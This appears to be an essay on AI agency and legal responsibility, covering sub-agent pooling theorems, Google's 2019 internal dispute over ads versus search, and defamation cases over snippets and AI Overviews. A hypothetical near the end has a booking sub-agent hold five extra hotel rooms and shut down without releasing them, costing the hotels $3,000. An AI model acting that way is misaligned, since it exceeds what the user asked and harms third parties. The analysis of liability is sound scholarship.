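gain = Σ pool(o) × ln pᵢ(o) − Σ pᵢ(o) × ln pᵢ(o)

Suppose a travel assistant has one sub-agent that prioritises price and another that prioritises speed. Both strongly favour a direct flight but disagree about the alternatives. Since their weights are equal, the pool multiplies the values they assign to each option and takes the square root.

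| | Direct flight | Cheap, long stopover | Dearer, short stopover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price sub-agent | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Speed sub-agent | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Before rescaling | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pool | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

By its own utilities, each sub-agent scores about −0.375 alone and −0.360 in the pool, a gain of roughly 0.016. The pool gives less probability to each sub-agent's second choice but more to the flight they both like best. If the assistant averaged their probabilities instead, the direct flight would stay at 0.90 and the others would get 0.05 each, leaving both sub-agents worse off than alone by about 0.042.

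Lee and colleagues prove that averaging members' probabilities can never make every member better off. Logarithmic pooling can't either when there are only two outcomes. If one member gives the direct flight a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.6, the pooled probability lies between the two, so the first member is worse off whatever the weights are.

With three or more outcomes, every member can gain from pooling, but this isn't guaranteed. If the price sub-agent put 0.90 on the cheap flight and the speed sub-agent put 0.90 on the more expensive one, with 0.05 on each remaining flight, both would lose at any positive weights. The assistant could still use the pool to book flights. The gains therefore indicate whether the members' goals suit each other, but the pool may work as a single goal even for members that would do better apart.

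The answer can also differ between levels. Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its sub-agents loses. For example, an airline might benefit from an alliance that its safety manager has good reason to dislike.

### How many sub-agents there are

Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent of this kind can be split into any number of sub-agents, all different from one another, whose pool is exactly the original agent. They assume that there are finitely many outcomes and that each has a nonzero probability.

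The travel assistant shows how easily this happens. Replace its sub-agents with a more extreme pair:

| | Direct flight | Cheap, long stopover | Dearer, short stopover |
|---|---|---|---|
| More extreme price sub-agent | 0.841 | 0.150 | 0.009 |
| More extreme speed sub-agent | 0.841 | 0.009 | 0.150 |
| Pool | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

The pool is the same as before, and each new member gains more, about 0.046. Giving all four sub-agents a quarter of the weight each also produces that pool, and all four gain. Someone who saw only which flights the assistant booked could not tell whether it had two members, had four, or was a single program with no members. Requiring every member to gain would not help them decide.

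The behaviour of the whole therefore cannot show how many sub-agents it has. Dobrev's proof that a model with several agents always has an equivalent with one also suggested this, and this result adds that the number can increase without limit. Counting sub-agents requires evidence from inside the system. If an engineer opens up the assistant and finds two programs, each with its own objective and each replaceable without changing the other, she has a good reason to count two sub-agents, which no list of bookings could give her. Lee and colleagues accept that the members in their model need not match any identifiable part of a trained network.

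The theorem also uses a very broad definition of an agent. A loaded die gives each face a probability, so by this definition it is an agent and can be divided into any number of sub-agents. The theorem is about probabilities, so it applies to a system as an agent only when there is some other reason to think the system is one.

### Who sets the exchange rate at Google

If Google Search has a single goal, someone or something has to decide how much of one objective to give up for another. The antitrust case over Google's search monopoly produced some evidence about who decides this, and the Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2023) lists the government's exhibits.

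Within advertising, employees explicitly set the rate at which goals trade off. Google's *Tuning for Smarties*, a January 2013 slide deck, defines "tuning" as adjusting the cost of different types of clicks and impressions, where an impression is one showing of an ad. In slides that the department published in 2023, Google staff discuss how some changes to the auction lead users to learn, over several weeks, to click on ads more or to ignore them. The staff wanted to include this effect when measuring long-term revenue, so that the later clicks lost because of an irritating ad would count against that ad. The software applies these trade-offs, but people decided what to measure and what cost to assign it.

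The trade-off between advertising and the rest of Search was much less settled. Gizmodo's *New Google Trial Docs Explain Why Search Is Worse* reports that Google was known for keeping the two sides apart. In early 2019, with search revenue behind plan, the writer of an internal Google email declared a "code yellow", which lasted seven weeks. The writer gave slow growth in the number of searches as one cause, and asked the recipients to keep the email to themselves because Google prided itself on not making its teams worry about revenue.

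The disagreement is clearest in Benedict Gomes's *Re: Getting ridiculous*, an email thread from February 2019, when Gomes was head of Search. His colleague Nick Fox wrote that the advertising team had a clear objective, whereas for Search "our objective function isn't revenue (or even queries)". He compared Google to a factory in which the advertising team was responsible for the price of each product and Search for the quantity. He thought the advertising team felt that Search was not doing enough about quantity.

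The finance team also wanted Search to add about two million daily desktop users in the United States and one million in Germany. Another colleague, Shashi Thakur, replied that nothing in the product could be adjusted to deliver a precise number of users. Executives had planned a company-wide target of 2% more commercial searches in 2019, but one of them had the growth figures removed, fearing that a leak would raise investors' expectations.

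Thakur explained why Search might even want fewer queries by comparing it to a shopping mall that helps people find things quickly. Shoppers look at fewer products on each visit but come back more often, so the mall earns more over time. On this view, the two sides shared a goal and disagreed only about how long to wait for the money.

Choosing how long to wait also means choosing an exchange rate between today's revenue and later revenue. In the three-page example, suppose that showing P instead of Q brings the user back for one extra search, worth 4 units of revenue. P then earns 6 units in total, 2 now and 4 later, while Q earns 5 now. A manager who values later revenue at less than three-quarters of today's would still choose Q, because the two pages tie at exactly three-quarters (2 + 0.75 × 4 = 5).

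By the end of the thread, Gomes was worried that Search was "getting too close to the money". He was willing to have his team investigate a loss of queries but not a loss of revenue.

By that spring, executives were bargaining over particular changes. Jerry Dischler's *Re: Important SQV Update*, a thread from April and May 2019, concerns a change to Google's Chrome browser that had reduced searches. Dischler, an advertising executive, wanted to recover the lost searches. Anil Sabharwal, whose team worked on Chrome, objected that undoing the change would be worse for users. He offered other changes to increase searches, so that gains from some launches would offset losses from others. Dischler pointed to the quarterly plan, the sales team's quotas and the share price, and asked what would be best "for Google overall".

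Sabharwal's offer resembles the deal that Wentworth and his co-author describe, in which each side concedes some changes to get others. But people made the offer, and they had to argue about each change because they had no agreed rate for trading one against another.

A Google spokesperson responded that the company's ordinary results are "not affected by our ads systems" or by the ads that appear for a query, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023). These two threads do not contradict him, because nobody in them proposes moving a web page up Google's results because it earns more, and much of the "ranking" that Dischler and Sabharwal discuss is the order of suggestions in Chrome's address bar.

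But revenue can affect what people see without changing the order of the links. Fox mentioned that the advertising team's approach had led to two and a half screens of ads for some searches on phones. A page about Paris, France, could rank first among the ordinary results and still be too far down for many people to reach. Dischler also wrote that the Search team was hurrying to launch a new mobile layout that would raise revenue considerably. If Google trades relevance for revenue, it is more likely to do so through the page layout than through the ranker.

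These emails are seven years old, heavily redacted, and part of the government's case against Google. They are good evidence of who argued about the trade-off in 2019, but weak evidence of how Google balances ads and answers in AI Mode today.

### Software or company

Google's revenue shortfall in 2019 was a rough, accidental version of the experiment in which the company weakens its click predictor to see whether other parts make up the lost revenue. The emails show that people noticed the shortfall, declared an emergency and looked for changes to launch. This is evidence against a unified goal in the software, but it isn't decisive, because automatic adjustments may have made up part of the loss before anyone noticed.

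Google's executives used different measures of success, and for several months they could not agree how much revenue a better product was worth. On this evidence, Google in 2019 looks more like a committee whose members have vetoes than a single utility maximiser.

But a company has ways to settle such disputes. When the finance team's request arrived, Thakur asked whether they could talk to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. List and Pettit observe that directors often have the authority to settle disagreements, so a company can avoid contradicting itself even when its members disagree. No known part of the search software has such authority over the others.

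Search and advertising may have different objectives because the company decided to separate them and the software carries out that decision. The reason for the separation would then lie with the people who chose it. Thakur credited the separation to Google's founders.

The case that the software has a unified goal would be stronger if the software itself set the trade-off between ads and search results. Suppose Google let a program decide how much space ads get on each page, and the program learned from whether users came back over the following months. Managers would still choose which outcome the program had to increase. But if users began to abandon pages with too many ads, the program could give more space to search results without waiting for an executive to decide.

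## Assigning responsibility for what the system does

Nobody signs a search results page, so when the words on it are false and damage someone's reputation, a court may have to decide who said them. In English and Australian defamation law, anyone who takes part in communicating a damaging statement to a reader is a "publisher" of it and may be liable. Google usually argues that it did not take part in this way.

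### Snippets, suggestions and links

In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (England, 2009), a company selling distance-learning courses in game design sued over forum posts that called them a scam. A snippet in Google's search results, the short extract under a link, repeated the accusation. Mr Justice Eady held that Google had not published the snippet, because the user typed the search terms and the software built the snippet automatically from someone else's page, with no Google employee involved. The company's complaints to Google did not change this, since Google could not edit the forum and was taking steps to block the pages the company had identified.

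A German businessman sued Google because its autocomplete feature suggested adding "Scientology" or "fraud" to his name. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google was in principle responsible for these suggestions. LG München I (2026), a later judgment of the Munich Regional Court, summarises the reasoning. Google's software processed users' queries and formed combinations of words from them, rather than only passing on other people's information. Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, however, and normally had to act only once it learned of a possible violation. In 2018 the same federal court was more lenient about ordinary search results. It held that search engine operators need to act only after specific notice of an obvious violation, reasoning that nobody could make sensible use of the internet without search engines.

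*Google v Duffy* (South Australia, 2017) went further than the English case on similar facts. Janice Duffy, a researcher in Adelaide, complained to Google about results that led to an American website, where posts accused her of stalking psychics. The appeal court upheld an award of A$100,000 plus interest. Google had designed its program to select and display extracts from such pages, so it took part in publishing them even though no employee had chosen the words. The law protects distributors, such as newsagents, who don't know what they are passing on, but Google lost that protection once it had received her complaint and had a reasonable time to respond.

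In *Google v Defteros* (2022), the High Court of Australia considered whether a link alone made Google responsible for the article it led to. George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer, had sued Google over a newspaper article that appeared in its search results, and the lower courts awarded him A$40,000. The High Court reversed this decision by five judges to two. The majority held that a link only helps a reader reach a page that someone else has written, and that Google had done nothing to encourage people to read this one. The dissenting judges thought that Google took part in publishing the article by running a business that directs people to such pages.

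### When the software writes the sentence

The Munich case concerned two related publishing companies. In January 2026, when someone typed the name of their online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. Its first source was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning mentioned neither publisher.

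The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they then used. A search eight days after the first complaint still produced a similar overview.

Google argued that its search engine merely displayed other people's information automatically. In LG München I, the court rejected this for several reasons:

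- The overview used its own words and structure, and it made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.
- Google had introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.
- Google could have compared the overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them.
- Ordinary links already make the web usable, so the overview did not deserve the special protection that search engines receive.

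Google also argued that users know they should check AI-written text against the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. A publisher can be liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if a reader could find the correction inside.

If Google had not been responsible, the publishers would have had little recourse, because the websites had never made the false statements and there was nobody else to sue. The game-design company in England could at least sue the forum and its users.

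The court issued a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, but rejected a few of the publishers' requests. Google said it intended to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have accepted similar liability for AI-written text under different areas of German law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question nationwide.

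| Case | Words in dispute | Who put them together | Result for Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designtechnica | Snippet | Software, from a forum page | Not a publisher |
| German autocomplete | Suggested search terms | Software, from users' queries | Responsible, normally after notice |
| Duffy | Snippets and linked pages | Software and the website's users | Liable after notice |
| Defteros | Linked article | A newspaper | Not a publisher |
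| Munich | AI Overview | Software, which added claims found in no source | Responsible for its own statement |

Google's responsibility mostly increases with how much its software adds. The English and South Australian snippet cases, which come from different legal systems, are the exception.

### The pending suits in North America

Customers of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, began cancelling contracts in late 2024. They had read on Google that the company had settled with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the attorney general had never sued it. Bensinger reported in 2025, in *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?*, that Wolf River's defamation suit against Google, then unresolved, was one of at least six American cases about AI-generated content.

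In a more recent case, a federal judge in Illinois let part of James Keene's suit against Google proceed in September 2026, as Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports. Keene is an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative. His amended complaint of 14 October alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence, and that one attributed this to a Wikipedia article that did not contain the claim. He alleges that false statements continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google about the problem. Keene has not yet proved his claims, and the ruling does not establish that Google defamed him.

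Two other plaintiffs say that AI Overviews falsely linked them to sex crimes. A man in Utah brought Murray v. Alphabet, which moved to federal court in May 2026. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026), he claims that the allegations appeared only in the AI Overview, so Google could not have copied them from an inaccurate page. In Ontario, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is seeking at least C$1.5 million after organisers cancelled a concert. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* quotes his claim that Google should owe no less for statements made by software than for statements made by a human spokesperson. No court had tested the claim when the article appeared.

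American plaintiffs often have to prove something about the defendant's state of mind, which is hard to do for a language model. As Bensinger explains, they therefore try to hold the company responsible. It helps if someone has reported the error, because the company can then know about it even if the software doesn't. In May 2025, a Georgia court dismissed a radio host's suit against OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT, partly because the journalist who received the statement had not trusted it and soon found that it was wrong.

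### Whether any court has blamed the software

None of these courts treated the software as a party that could be liable. They asked which of its outputs to attribute to the company. The Munich court came closest to treating the software as an actor, because it described the AI as making statements. But it attributed those statements, which the running system had produced, to Google as the provider, and the injunction binds Google.

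The Munich court held Google responsible because the software composed a new statement and Google controlled the software. The court did not need to decide whether the system had goals. By the definitions compared earlier, the software that writes AI Overviews is only a borderline agent, and the result would have been the same if the software were not an agent at all.

The radio host's lawyer argued that Frankenstein could not create a murderous monster and then deny any part in the murders. The comparison is useful because the creature in Mary Shelley's novel is clearly an agent. It makes plans and wants revenge, and readers still blame its maker.

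### Accountability without blame

Floridi and Sanders, whose definition of an agent requires interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, distinguish accountability from responsibility, which people usually treat as one thing. They call an agent accountable if it is the source of some good or harm, and so is the right thing to correct. They call it responsible if it also deserves praise or blame, which requires intentions and some understanding of what it did. A search-and-rescue dog can do good and a trainer can correct its mistakes, but nobody thinks the dog has moral duties.

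They suggest that people can respond to a harmful program by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Something similar happened in the Munich case, where the software's output improved without anyone having to decide whether it felt remorse. Google said that the disputed overview had disappeared after an update through machine learning, and a later overview warned readers not to confuse the shop with a dubious business.

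The injunction against Google was also closer to accountability than to blame. German law lets a court order someone to stop an interference without finding that they were at fault. MacIsaac's argument for punitive damages, by contrast, is an argument for blaming Google.

Calling a program accountable may add nothing to saying that it needs fixing. A mechanic replaces faulty brakes without holding them accountable. Floridi and Sanders could answer that an adaptive program needs a different kind of correction, since it may cause the same harm in a new way after someone blocks the old one. But a person still has to carry out the correction and pay for it. If nobody has a duty to do so, the program's accountability doesn't help the people it harms.

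Some researchers who study how software steers its users leave open whether the software is a moral agent, because its effects raise moral questions either way. If a recommender learns to favour misleading headlines, it makes sense to correct the program. Blame depends on what people at the company could have foreseen, and on whether they let the program keep favouring those headlines after they noticed that doing so made money.

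### Two kinds of identity

The story of the seventeen AI copies and the defence contractor's network shows how hard it can be to find anyone to correct or blame. Arbel and colleagues argue that the problem involves two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals.

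They defend the second kind with the example of a Wal-Mart employee who murders several people. The law may hold Wal-Mart liable if a manager ordered the killings or ignored warning signs. But it would be perverse if only Wal-Mart could be liable, because the employee knew the plan and could have chosen not to commit the murders. They argue the same will be true of capable AI agents, whose owners cannot watch every decision.

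When penalties are aimed at the agents themselves, whom to punish depends on the agents' goals. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either one succeeds, the law has to punish both. A court would face the same choice with an orchestrator and its sub-agents, and, as the previous section showed, it couldn't tell from behaviour alone how many sub-agents there are.

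### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid this counting problem with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, which would provide thin identity.

An AI manager would hold a secret digital key that lets it act for the A-corp. It could give other AIs limited permissions, for example to compare hotels but not book one, or to spend up to $100. Each action would carry a digital signature, so investigators could trace a bad booking through the chain of permissions to the A-corp and its owners. The A-corp could not escape liability by arguing that one of these AIs had exceeded its authority, because that AI would have no separate legal identity.

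Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and an A-corp that causes harm can lose both. Its manager therefore has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Suppose one AI has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The first might let the second look for a taxi to the airport, but giving it the key would be unwise. A-corps that share control with the wrong AIs would waste their resources and close, leaving the more coherent ones.

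This part of the proposal is a prediction that nobody has tested on real A-corps. Google gives some reason to doubt it, since the company stayed rich throughout its executives' dispute in 2019. A wealthy A-corp might also survive for years with managers who disagree, so a court could not assume that it had a single goal just because it was still in business.

### A booking that harms someone else

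Google's travel booking feature currently leaves the last step to the user, but suppose a later version completes bookings itself. The woman in Chicago asks it for four nights in Paris at about $150 a night. A hotel sub-agent reserves a room at each of six small hotels, waits for prices to drop, keeps the cheapest room and shuts down without releasing the other five. Those five hotels turn away other guests and lose $3,000 in total (five rooms for four nights at $150 a night).

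| Who pays | What this would deter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | Careless requests | She asked for one room and never saw the other reservations |
| The hotel sub-agent | Nothing | It owned nothing and has stopped running |
| The orchestrator | Loose instructions to sub-agents, if it has resources to lose | It may have none |
| The company that supplied the AI model | Faults in the model | It may not control how Google uses the model |
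| Google | Poor testing and monitoring across all bookings | It may be unable to prevent some errors at a reasonable cost |
| An A-corp that Google owns | Careless sharing of permissions | It cannot pay more than it has |

Google is the best party to hold responsible if it designed and runs the booking system, because it can see the pattern across thousands of trips and make the software release unused rooms. If another company supplied a defective sub-agent, Google could try to recover the money from that company, and the hotels would not have to work out which program failed.

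To illustrate how much the choice matters, suppose that holding extra rooms earns Google an average of $1 per trip, because more people complete a booking, and that one trip in 1,000 causes a $3,000 loss.

| Rule | Google's expected cost per trip | Gain or loss from holding extra rooms |
|---|---|---|
| The woman pays | $0 | Gains $1 |
| Google pays every time | $3 | Loses $2 |
| Google pays, but the hotels trace one case in four | $0.75 | Gains $0.25 |
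| An A-corp pays, with only $500 in assets | $0.50 | Gains $0.50 |

The third row shows the argument for thin identity. If signed records let the hotels trace every booking, the same rule on damages gives Google a reason to stop. The last row assumes that Google can replace an A-corp that has run out of money, and that Google owes nothing beyond what it put in.

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they have invested. They argue that this would encourage people to use A-corps, and that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented does not deter harm. Courts could still pursue the owners' other assets if an A-corp had too little capital or was used to hide fraud, and the rules could become stricter if experience showed a need. But in the hotel case, Google could have prevented the harm with a simple change to the software, so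 a rule that protected its other assets would be hard to justify.

### Whether calling the system an agent protects the company

Some people worry that calling a search engine an agent gives its provider an excuse to avoid responsibility. Google might say that the booking system made its own decision and is therefore responsible for it.

The existence of one agent doesn't excuse another, as the legal treatment of companies shows. The law treats an ordinary corporation as a single actor, although it consists of shareholders, managers and employees who are agents themselves. The corporation remains the same company after every employee has left, and it can be liable even when nobody knows which employee did wrong. When the employee is known, the law can often hold both the employee and the company liable.

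The comparison is weaker in two places. An employer can often avoid liability for something an employee did entirely outside the job, as Wal-Mart might after the rampage. AI agents do unexpected things often enough that a provider might use this defence regularly. Under the A-corp rule, the A-corp could not use this defence, but its owners would still have limited liability. Employees also have wages, careers and freedom to lose. A sub-agent usually has none of these, so moving liability from Google to its software would leave the hotels with nobody to collect from.

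In the court cases so far, Google has argued that its software is automatic and passive, and has not needed to call it an agent. This kind of argument succeeded in Designtechnica and Defteros. It failed in Munich because the court found that the software had composed something new. At least in that case, describing the software as more active made Google more responsible.

If a legislature gave Google's booking agent a legal identity of its own, the hotels' lawyers would first want to know whether they could still sue Google. A law that made the agent liable as well as Google would leave the hotels no worse off, so the main danger is a law that makes the agent liable instead of Google.
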